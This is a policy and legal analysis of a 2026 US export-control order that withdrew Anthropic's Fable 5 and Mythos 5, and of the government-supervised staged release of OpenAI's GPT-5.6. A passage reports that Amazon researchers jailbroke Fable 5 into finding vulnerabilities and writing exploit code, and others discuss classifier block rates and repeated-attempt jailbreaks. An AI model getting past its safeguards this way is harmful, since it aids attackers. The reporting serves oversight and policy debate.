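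Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost daily, at first by video and then, on 15 June, at the Commerce Department. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter allowing more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 became available to the public again on 1 July.

### Why Americans lost access too

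Lutnick's letter did not forbid Americans in the United States from using either model. But American export rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, with a few exceptions, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' citizenship or residency status while they were using its service. An internet address shows roughly where a customer is and a payment card shows where the bank is, but neither can distinguish a Canadian engineer in Texas from an American colleague.

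A check that missed some foreign users would still have left the company at legal risk. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 million of a service's users are foreign persons and a new check correctly identifies 99% of them. The other 500,000 would get in, and the government could treat each as an unlicensed export. Under 50 U.S.C. 4819, a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million.

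Anthropic could perhaps have kept serving a few American organisations that could vouch for their staff. It would have had to identify them and get their assurances on a Friday evening, with criminal penalties for mistakes. Lutnick's second letter used a list of organisations, but it also exempted their foreign employees, so the organisations did not have to sort staff by nationality.

The requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein pointed out that this could shut out some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

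### The two legal powers Lutnick cited

Lutnick's order took the form of an "is informed" letter from the Bureau of Industry and Security. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). They usually concern particular buyers suspected of links to weapons programmes, but the letter to Anthropic covered every foreign person in the world.

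One of the two powers that Lutnick cited, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), lets the bureau require a licence for specific exports that pose an unacceptable risk of use by, or diversion to, military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for finding such a risk. But the firm found no precedent for using these provisions to control exports to every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose. The word "specific" is also a problem for the government, because the letter covered all exports of both models.

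The other power was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which had never been used in this way. *(Reuters' export-control expert described the June letter as its first use.)*

The section covers emerging technologies essential to national security. It requires the commerce secretary to control technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)" and permits interim controls, such as notifying one person that an export needs a licence, as the text on LegalFix shows. Under subsection (a), the president must identify the technology through a regular process with the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments that includes a public comment period, according to CustomsMobile's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*.

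On a plain reading, an "is informed" letter lets the government quickly control a technology it has already identified. Fable 5 had been public for three days, so it can hardly have had its own comment period, and Commerce has not publicly pointed to an earlier finding that covered it. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the bureau, later told Congress that the letter had no interagency review and needed none. He was comparing "is informed" letters with licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review. His answer doesn't explain how the department satisfied subsection (a).

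Commerce can reasonably reply that Congress itself cited a letter to one person as an example of an interim control, presumably so that the department could act before finishing a rule. This power would be of little use in an emergency if the government always had to complete a public identification first.

### Whether using a model exports it

Even if Commerce could control the models, it had to show that letting someone use them was an export. Exporting an item ordinarily means sending or taking it out of the country. When a customer in Paris types a question into Fable 5, the customer receives only the answer, and the model stays on a server.

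For a foreign national inside the United States, Commerce has to rely on the deemed-export rule, 15 C.F.R. 734.13(b), which applies only to a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the bureau has traditionally taken a release to mean the transfer of something that reveals the technology, with source code as the standard example. When the bureau revised the rules in 2016, it wrote that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release and that potential access is not one. Fable 5 customers never see the model's weights, architecture or source code.

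The bureau had also considered cloud services, in which customers use software that runs on the provider's computers. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau treated remote use as outside export controls as long as the customer receives no technology or source code. Companies have widely relied on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent his letter. An agency can change its position, but it would normally be expected to explain why, and Lutnick's letter did not.

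Anthropic might also have invoked 15 C.F.R. 734.7, which exempts published software. The Harvard essay calls this "a plausible out" because the exception covers software that a company has widely disseminated. But if customers never receive the software when they use Fable 5, as the cloud argument holds, it is hard to claim that Anthropic published it by selling them access. A lawyer could argue both in the alternative, though the cloud argument looks much stronger.

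### The best argument for Commerce

The department's position is easiest to defend if the controlled technology includes the model's answers. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein suggests this could cover answers that help someone build tools for cyberattacks. Customers receive the answers, so there would be little dispute over whether a "release" had occurred. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on 15 June, before Bloomberg published the letter.

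The published text made this theory harder to apply. Lutnick imposed the requirement on the two models by name and did not mention particular answers or the controlled items those answers would help someone develop. Most of what Fable 5 produces has nothing to do with cyberattacks, so the government would have to defend the ban as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

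Commerce could also point to distillation, in which a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. If enough answers let a rival reproduce part of a model's ability, using the model transfers more than a service. The Harvard essay responds with a comparison to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The rule on deemed exports expressly excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can, with effort, reconstruct source code from it.

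The order's worldwide scope has a good practical reason. A foreign intelligence service that wanted to use Fable 5 would probably do so through an intermediary, such as a front company in a friendly country or a student in California, so a licence requirement limited to China and Russia would be easy to evade. But the same reasoning would justify almost any worldwide ban on a technology that a hostile government might want.

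The letter was probably easiest to justify where it restricted foreign employees who could handle the model weights. It was much harder to justify as a ban on ordinary customers, who accounted for nearly all of its effect. Commerce could have used clearer methods. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could define the worrying capabilities and place them in a temporary control category, 0Y521, so that every developer would at least know where the threshold was.

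### What Amazon reported and what it proved

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which is a large investor in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. They had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. For one of these, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit it. Sacks, who gave the administration's side, described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon".

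Anthropic disputed how serious this was. On 12 June it wrote that it had received only verbal evidence from the government, and that the vulnerabilities in a demonstration it had reviewed were minor and already known. In later tests, it found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit demonstration.

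If those tests are right, the reported results gave attackers nothing they could not already get from other models. But the tests are Anthropic's own, and they cover only the tasks in Amazon's report. A way around a safeguard can work on harder tasks than the ones its discoverers tried. Anthropic says this workaround did not expose any of the hacking abilities unique to Mythos, but the government has not published evidence that would let outsiders check.

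The company's first account was also incomplete. Its 12 June statement mentioned minor vulnerabilities but not the exploit code, which the company disclosed on 30 June. It may not have had the full report on the first evening, but the omission made the government's concern look less serious than it was.

Many security experts sided with Anthropic. In an open letter to Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, published on Sunday 14 June, they asked the administration to lift the restrictions. Reuters reported more than 80 signatories, and Fortune counted more than 125 by 16 June. They included the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, and Vinh Nguyen, a former AI official at the NSA. They wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". The signatories know what security teams need, so the letter is good evidence of the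 harm the order did. It is weaker evidence about the danger, since the government had not made its case public.

The Amazon report also doesn't fully explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards from the start and for which Anthropic relied mainly on choosing users carefully. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) says that officials worried about access for partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That concern fits better and would match the legal ground about diversion to foreign intelligence, though Lutnick named no partner in the parts of his letter that journalists quoted.

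At a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July, Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Kessler about a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the report. According to S&P Global, he said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's own evaluation of the risk of letting the model spread. When pressed on who had done the evaluation, he said that this work was CAISI's responsibility.

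Kessler's answer is compatible with the Journal's report, since a call from Jassy could have prompted an evaluation. It is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's account of CAISI's conclusions. The company says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the researchers thought that of the original safeguards, the department needed another reason to find the risk unacceptable. It may have had one, because even strong safeguards can leave too much risk when the model is unusually dangerous. But Kessler did not describe the evaluation's findings.

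### The relief on 26 June and the terms on 30 June

Lutnick addressed the second letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. It removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick wrote that talks had "yielded significant progress" and that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He also reserved the right to adjust the requirements.

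The letter did not mention Fable 5, so the public could not use it for four more days, while selected organisations could use a different model that had fewer safeguards. That makes sense if the department trusted the organisations on its list more than it trusted any filter. The arrangement also gave the government a direct say over which customers Anthropic could serve, something officials had sought less formally in April.

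The third letter, also to Brown, ended the licence requirement for both models. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), another law firm's analysis, lists three commitments that Lutnick attributed to Anthropic:

- to detect and address security risks proactively
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing current and future models
- to inform the government of malicious activity

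In the final paragraph of its letter, Commerce reserved the right to reconsider and reimpose a licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. The company says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to the less capable Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. Anthropic admits that the new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

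The 99% figure applies only to one known technique, not to new ones. An attacker can also try repeatedly. If one attempt in 100 got through, someone who made 100 attempts would succeed once on average, although Anthropic monitors for misuse and says the few answers that get through may not contain enough detail to help. The classifier fixed the reported problem well by Anthropic's account, but the company doubts that any developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

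The reported terms did not require Anthropic to check anyone's nationality, even though on 12 June the department had treated access by any foreign person as risky enough to need a licence. By 1 July foreign customers could use Fable 5 again, with a better filter and a promise of closer cooperation. Better filters do reduce what a hostile intelligence service could get from the model, but the terms suggest that the government cared more about Anthropic's safeguards and cooperation than about where its customers came from.

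Lutnick announced the outcome on X, writing that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted by the Miami Herald. The word "approve" suggests that the model needed government permission, although four weeks earlier the president had signed an executive order disclaiming any mandatory licensing of new models.

### How these promises differ from voluntary ones

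Much of what Anthropic promised expanded on nearly two years of work with the government on testing models before release. In its 30 June post, it offered the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, dedicated staff, computing power for research and faster reports of serious jailbreaks. A company could make all of these promises voluntarily, and Anthropic described some as its own proposals.

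In February, Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause development without needing any official's agreement. But if it now stopped working with the government on release protocols, Commerce could itself decide that the company had failed to keep its commitments and take its models off the market again. Spencer Fane notes that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing the controls and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal.

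This matters more because the commitments are vague. It is harder for a company to prove that it has done enough to "work with the government" than to prove that it delivered a report on time, especially if the two sides disagree about a future launch. If officials asked Anthropic to hold back a new model for another month, nothing in the three published commitments would clearly require it to agree, but its lawyers would have to consider whether refusing might count as a breach.

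Anthropic also made these promises while it was losing sales of its newest products. It had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing a few weeks earlier, and investors had valued it at more than $900 billion. A company in that position has good reason to accept terms it would otherwise dispute. The government had reasons to settle too, because a long ban could have damaged confidence in the whole American AI industry, as Rozenshtein observed. But Anthropic had less leverage, because only the government could end the ban.

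The reservation clause adds little to Commerce's legal power. Commerce could have sent Anthropic another "is informed" letter without it, and if the first letter exceeded the statute, a second on the same grounds would too. In practice, the clause ties a future order to Anthropic's conduct, which neither the White House promises of 2023 nor the company's own safety policy did.

Anthropic still objected to how the government had acted. It had said on 12 June that officials should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". When its models returned, it again asked for strong regulation that would apply equally to all frontier developers. It also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposed scale rates a jailbreak by how much it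 adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score low on the first of these, and an agreed scale would at least have given the two sides a common way to argue about it.

### What a court could review

Anthropic negotiated, though it could also have applied for a licence or sued. In the Pentagon case, it had taken 17 days from filing to get a preliminary injunction, almost as long as the whole export-control episode. A lawsuit would also have put Anthropic in court against the officials who could restore its models at any time.

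The company's chances in court were worse than the doubts about the statute suggest. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) ordinarily lets a judge decide what a statute means when someone challenges a federal agency. But 50 U.S.C. 4821 exempts decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the APA's provisions on judicial review. A company can still bring a constitutional claim or argue that the department acted entirely outside its powers. FedEx made the second kind of argument in *Federal Express v. Department of Commerce* (2022), and the D.C. Circuit rejected it under a very demanding standard. Showing that Commerce chose the weaker reading of "release" might therefore not be enough to win.

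Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June. Its developers include Canadians working in Canada, who lost access to Fable 5. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes the company as calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". "Existential" may be an exaggeration, since Anthropic's other models remained available, but a small company that had built its product around Fable 5 could lose ground to competitors.

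Legion asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction. It argued that the government had exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, the Administrative Procedure Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The last is a sanctions law that protects the exchange of "informational materials", and Legion argued that this protection covered its use of the model. Lutnick's letter had not relied on that law, so the argument would matter mainly if the government turned to it as an alternative.

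Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, which left little for an injunction to stop. Legion could argue that the dispute is still live because Commerce has reserved the right to reimpose them. No court is publicly known to have ruled in the case or decided whether the June order was lawful.

### The questions from Congress

On 18 June, House Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and House Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin sent Lutnick 12 questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the process for identifying emerging technologies, what evidence it had of a military-intelligence risk, and whether other public models had the same capability. They also asked whether officials had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem before the order. That last question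 concerns the main point of disagreement with Sacks, who said that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

They asked for a reply by 26 June, the day Lutnick partly lifted the controls. Commerce is not known to have published one. In testimony in July, Kessler answered the question about interagency review and part of the question about who had assessed the model, but did not disclose the criteria or the evidence.

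At the same hearing, Representative Ami Bera praised Anthropic's cooperation and asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler pointed to the voluntary review in the president's June order. He added that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow it.

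## The staged release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request

By 24 June 2026, twelve days after the export-control order that took Fable 5 offline, the White House had asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. OpenAI agreed. It opened a limited preview to about 20 companies on 26 June and released the model to the public on 9 July. Officials cited no law, and nobody has reported that they threatened a penalty.

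### How the request reached OpenAI

OpenAI had been previewing GPT-5.6 to government officials for about a month before the limited launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had held meetings at the White House in early June, according to Axios. OpenAI and the government began working on the release before Anthropic withdrew its models.

The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which made the request, cannot impose export controls, but the Commerce Department can. On 24 June Altman discussed GPT-5.6 with Lutnick, who had signed the letter to Anthropic. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which relays reporting by the technology news site The Information, describes the conversation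 as a warning. In that account, OpenAI had already shared its plan for a limited release with senior officials when Lutnick called and told it not to proceed until more agencies had signed off.

Gold pointed out that the request came from the White House and the Anthropic order from Commerce, which left AI companies unsure who was in charge. The difference probably didn't reassure OpenAI much, since the official who could turn the request into an order was also on the phone.

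Altman told staff about the limited preview in a memo on 25 June, according to The Information. He wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period" and that he hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later" if all went well.

Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. In April, officials had objected to wider access to Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had already chosen to release that model to a small group.

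### What customer-by-customer approval meant

OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly in public than Altman did to his staff. It wrote that it was starting with trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which might mean only that officials knew who the partners were. Approving the list, as Altman described it to staff, means that officials could also remove names. On X, Altman wrote that he didn't like "the government picking the customers", as quoted in a Reuters report in TechCentral. Picking customers might also include proposing names.

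Judging by his memo, OpenAI probably proposed each company and officials accepted or rejected it. But neither side published a procedure or any criteria, and OpenAI did not name the partners, so it is unknown whether officials rejected anyone. A security firm that saw a competitor get access first would not have known whether to complain to OpenAI or the White House.

The limit on GPT-5.6 was tighter than the one on Mythos 5, Anthropic's most powerful model, even though Anthropic was under a binding order and OpenAI had received only a request. On 26 June, the day the GPT-5.6 preview opened, Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5, about five times as many approved users as GPT-5.6 had. OpenAI expected to add more companies the following week. Fable 5 returned to public sale on 1 July, so for eight days Anthropic could sell its new model to anyone while access to GPT-5.6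 was still restricted.

### The administration's reasons

An unnamed source gave the administration's most specific explanation, telling Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. The source said that officials wanted to be sure companies had adequate safeguards for models that capable, and that the administration had not suddenly decided to be stricter with the industry. On the record, the White House said only that it was working with AI companies on "shared approaches".

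OpenAI's test results support the comparison with Mythos. *GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI's public launch post, includes scores on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get from reaching a flaw in a program to running code of its choice there. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful of the three versions, scored 73.5%, compared with 74.2% for Mythos Preview, 78% for Mythos 5 and 47.9% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI ran its cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, so Sol's score indicates what someone could do with the model after getting past most of its protections.

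The same results make it harder to explain why the smallest version, Luna, also had to wait. Luna scored 33.2% on ExploitBench, well below GPT-5.5, which ChatGPT users already had. It also did worse than GPT-5.5 on two of the other three cybersecurity tests in the post. OpenAI may have wanted to launch all three versions together, and it is unclear whether officials had a specific concern about Luna.

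GPT-5.6's capabilities were probably not the only reason for the government's request. On 22 June, two days before Altman told staff about the request, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised security model. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported that the model rivalled Mythos's capabilities but drew far less political pushback than Anthropic's models had. OpenAI announced the update as part of its work with security companies and researchers, but it intended GPT-5.6 for everyone with a ChatGPT account. Officials may have worried most about strong hacking skills in a product for the general public, which would also fit their concern about Fable 5.

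### What OpenAI objected to

OpenAI complied with the request and criticised it the same day. Altman wrote in his memo that the company had told the government this method of release was "not our preferred long term model". In its launch post, OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It called the limited preview a "short-term step" that it was taking because "we believe it is the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks".

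Altman objected to the selection of customers, not to oversight in general. He wrote on X that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea". OpenAI also did not oppose a staged release as such. According to Axios, it had thought it might need to stagger the launch, but had not expected the government to approve each customer or to limit the number to around 20.

Altman was right to separate the two. A government laboratory can test a model equally well whether the developer has 20 customers or 2,000. Restricting the preview to a small, vetted group is a sensible precaution, because it limits the damage if the tests reveal a serious flaw. But officials could have had most of that protection from a published rule, for instance that only companies with a security team and verified accounts may join. OpenAI could have applied such a rule itself, without the White House having to choose between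 companies.

### From the preview to the public launch

During the preview, CAISI ran further tests on GPT-5.6. OpenAI sent technical experts to stay in Washington and answer questions, according to Axios. Altman dealt with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) also names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross among the officials involved.

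On Tuesday 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". Late that night OpenAI announced a public launch for Thursday. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reports that the company also immediately began expanding preview access globally. On 9 July OpenAI started releasing the model through ChatGPT, Codex and the API.

The White House rejected the description of its role as a green light. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios, adding that companies alone decide when to release a model and how widely. The official was right about the law, and even the voluntary review called for in the president's June order did not yet exist. But the statement is much harder to accept as an account of the previous two weeks. If the government was approving customers one at a time, as Altman told his staff,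 OpenAI was not deciding the scope of the release alone. The two accounts are compatible only in the sense that OpenAI had chosen to let officials decide.

### What changed during the 13 days

Altman told CNBC on 9 July that OpenAI had made "many changes" during talks with the administration, but he did not list them, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). OpenAI wrote that it had worked with expert organisations and trusted partners during the preview to attack the model's defences and strengthen its safeguards.

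Safeguards mattered a lot for this model because its training had not made it much harder to misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), its safety report for the limited launch, compared how well Sol and earlier models resisted jailbreaks without the product's filters. Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. Since Sol was also far better at exploiting software flaws, the filters had to provide the extra protection. OpenAI had classified all three versions as "High" for cyber risk, one level below "Critical", the top level in its risk framework.

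OpenAI's public documents contain little evidence of how far the filters improved. In July it wrote that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity, but the comparison was with previous models' safeguards, not the preview version's. Its figures for automated red-teaming also show no extra work. OpenAI reported over 700,000 hours of computing time (measured on a standard chip) on 26 June and approximately 700,000 on 9 July.

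OpenAI's June and July posts show two changes. In June, OpenAI warned preview users that safeguards might block legitimate requests, and said it would use their feedback to reduce the problem. By July, people using ChatGPT or Codex could retry a prompt on a less capable model. OpenAI also announced in July that it was taking additional steps, not mentioned in June, to restrict access "to high-risk entities and in high-risk jurisdictions". In his letter to Anthropic, Lutnick had cited the danger that foreign military intelligence services would get hold of its models, so officials may well have asked OpenAI for something similar, though OpenAI did not attribute the restriction to them.

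OpenAI could plausibly have made real improvements to GPT-5.6's safeguards in 13 days. Some of them rely on a second model that reads a conversation and judges whether it could lead to harm, and OpenAI says it can update these safeguards quickly without retraining its classifiers. There is no public sign that OpenAI retrained GPT-5.6 itself. To measure what the delay achieved, someone would have to run the same attacks against the safeguards in place on 26 June and those in place on 9 July. CAISI may have done this but has not published any results.

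### Why a company agrees to a request it could refuse

Economists have studied a similar question in environmental policy, which is why firms often agree to cut pollution more than the law requires. Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli set out the basic theory in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). In their model, a regulator proposes a voluntary cut, and if the firm refuses, the legislature may impose a mandatory one. The firm agrees if the voluntary cut costs less than the mandatory cut would, after multiplying the mandatory cost by the probability that the legislature acts. The regulator can also gain, because it avoids the trouble and expense of legislation. Whether the environment is better protected depends partly on how strong the threat is and on which side has more bargaining power.

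The same reasoning applies to a release date, and the invented company Larch used a simple version of it to weigh a two-week wait against a possible order. In general terms, let *D* be the cost to the company of the delay that officials request, *K* the cost of an order, and *p* the probability of an order if the company refuses. The company should agree if

*D* < *p* × *K*

or, put differently, if it thinks that the probability of an order is higher than *D*/*K*.

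Suppose OpenAI wanted only to minimize the number of days without a general release. GPT-5.6 waited 13 days, and Commerce kept its controls on Fable 5 for 18. If OpenAI had expected a 13-day delay from agreeing and an 18-day delay from an order, it should have agreed only if it thought the chance of an order was above 13/18, or 0.72. That is a high threshold, and a company in that position might easily have refused and risked an order.

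But an order could also cause losses that continue after it ends. Customers who lose a model overnight may build their products on a competitor's and never come back. Suppose this lasting loss is another 30 units. The total loss from an order is then 48, and the threshold falls to 13/48, or 0.27. OpenAI would now agree even if it thought an order was fairly unlikely. A request can cause lasting losses as well, especially while a competitor's model is on sale. If OpenAI permanently lost 11 units of business from the delay on top of the 13, the threshold would rise to 0.5.

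All of these numbers are invented except the two durations, which OpenAI didn't know when it decided. On 26 June, Fable 5 had been offline for two weeks and had no return date. A company that feared an outage of several months would have had a much lower threshold.

The formula also assumes that a company that agrees is safe from an order. Anthropic's experience gave OpenAI reason to doubt this. Anthropic had worked with the government on Fable 5's safeguards, and the authorities raised no objections when it announced the planned release, according to The Decoder. Let *q* be the probability of an order even after the company agrees. The benefit of agreeing is then (*p* − *q*) × *K*. With *K* at 48, *p* at 0.5 and *q* at 0.1, agreeing saves 19.2 units, which is more than the 13 units lost to the delay. If *q* is 0.3, agreeing saves 9.6 units, which is less than the delay, so the company does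 better to refuse. Officials who punish companies that have cooperated therefore give companies less reason to agree to future requests.

Officials can also ask for more when the threat of an order is strong. If OpenAI had put the chance of an order at 50% and trusted the government to leave it alone once it agreed, it would have accepted a delay that lost it up to 24 units. The length of a voluntary delay may therefore depend as much on how seriously the company takes the threat as on how long the tests take.

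OpenAI faced stronger pressure in one respect than firms in the pollution theory. A mandatory pollution law would usually apply to a whole industry, so a firm can hope that its competitors will make the concessions needed to prevent it. But Commerce can send an "is informed" letter to a single company, so OpenAI could not have expected Google or Meta to share the consequences if it had refused.

### Other reasons OpenAI may have had

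OpenAI might have agreed without fearing an order, so its compliance doesn't prove that it felt threatened. If the delay also brought security benefits worth *S* and goodwill worth *G*, the condition becomes *D* < *p* × *K* + *S* + *G*. When *S* and *G* together exceed the cost of the delay, the company agrees even if *p* is zero.

OpenAI had security concerns of its own. It wrote in June that benchmarks cannot capture every way people may use a model or combine it with other tools, and gave this uncertainty as one reason for a phased release. That may explain some kind of preview, but it does not explain why the government had to approve each customer, a condition OpenAI opposed. The timing also suggests that officials delayed the release more than OpenAI's own doubts did, because the company announced the launch date on the same day that the government's reported go-ahead became known.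 However, both sides could have been waiting for the same tests.

OpenAI was also considering going public. Altman had told employees it could do so within the next year, according to Windows Report's *GPT-5.6 Could Release This Month, Exact Date Unclear for Now*, which repeated reporting by The Information. An order removing OpenAI's best model could have frightened investors just before an offering, but so could a slow launch, since they would be paying for growth. The plan to go public would have increased both *K* and *D*, and it is hard to say which effect was larger. No report connects the plan to the decision on GPT-5.6.

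There is better evidence for goodwill. According to a Bloomberg report relayed by Mint, Altman told staff that they needed to work with the administration on officials' input about safety and restrictions, even where the company disagreed. OpenAI also hoped to help design the process for future releases, and a public fight would have reduced its influence over that process. But goodwill is difficult to separate from fear when the officials can also impose an order. The same report mentions that OpenAI employees worried that the government's actions against Anthropic could affect their own launch schedule.

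OpenAI's public criticism fits this mixture of motives. The company would probably have kept its objections private if it had only wanted to please officials. Stating them publicly made sense if it expected more requests, because quiet agreement would have made it harder to refuse the same terms for the next model.

OpenAI's own explanation is the strongest evidence that it took the possibility of an order seriously. No law prevented it from releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but it called a limited preview the best route to broad availability, and Altman told staff it was the best path to a wide release as soon as possible. Waiting two weeks could be the quickest way to launch a finished product only if OpenAI expected someone to stop or reverse an earlier launch.

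## The voluntary review framework and the White House accord

On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered a formal review of frontier models and gave agencies 60 days to design it. They had not finished when officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 about three weeks later. The agencies completed the design around 1 August and briefed selected companies, but the White House would not publish it. On 29 September, six companies signed a separate accord, promising to monitor their own models and accept outside reviews.

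### Which models the order covers

The review applies to "covered frontier models". Under section 3(a) of the White House order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency must develop classified benchmarks (standard tests) for AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model counts as covered. The NSA's director makes that decision after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser.

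The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), finds it notable that an intelligence agency, the NSA, has the final say rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The NSA is well qualified to judge hacking ability, but it was already using Mythos Preview in April, and an agency that wants early access to powerful models has some reason to set the threshold low.

The benchmarks measure only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not reach a threshold based on them.

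Because the tests are classified, a company can't simply run them on its own model, but Section 3(b)(i) lets it ask the government whether a model under development is covered. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model is over the threshold without learning by how much or on which tasks. The order doesn't specify any test result that would stop a launch.

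Section 3(c) rules out mandatory licensing for the development, publication, release or distribution of new models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as their authority to forbid a launch, although they keep their powers under other laws.

### When the 30 days begin and end

A May draft of the order allowed the government up to 90 days of access, and Trump abruptly decided not to sign it, according to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. *BGR Analysis Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), from the lobbying firm BGR Group, reports that some industry officials pushed for 14 days. The version Trump signed allows 30 days and adds the commerce secretary to the officials whom the agencies must consult.

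Reporters have disagreed about when the 30 days end. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) puts the end at the public release, while Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* puts it at "any wider release". Under Section 3(b)(ii) of the order, the period ends when the model is released to "other trusted partners", which normally means the limited preview.

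The next clause supports this reading because, under it, developers and the government choose those partners together. Suppose a company plans to open a preview to partners on 1 October and launch publicly on 1 November. If the 30 days are counted back from the preview, the government's access can begin on 1 September. If they are counted back from the public launch, it can begin on 2 October, a day after the partners get the model. It would be hard for officials to help choose partners for a model they had not yet seen. The two readings give the same date only if the company releases the model to everyone at once, without a preview.

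Thirty days is the maximum, and a developer that offers one week is still taking part. The order also sets no minimum gap between the preview and the public launch.

The order's other provisions help explain why the government wanted to get access to models before the partners. Under Section 2, agencies are to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber defence tools, including covered models where appropriate. The section also creates a clearinghouse under the Treasury to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Officials and chosen defenders who have a model first can repair some flaws before attackers can use the same model to find them.

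GPT-5.6 had followed roughly this sequence before the framework existed, and the public got it about six weeks after the government did.

### Who saw the framework

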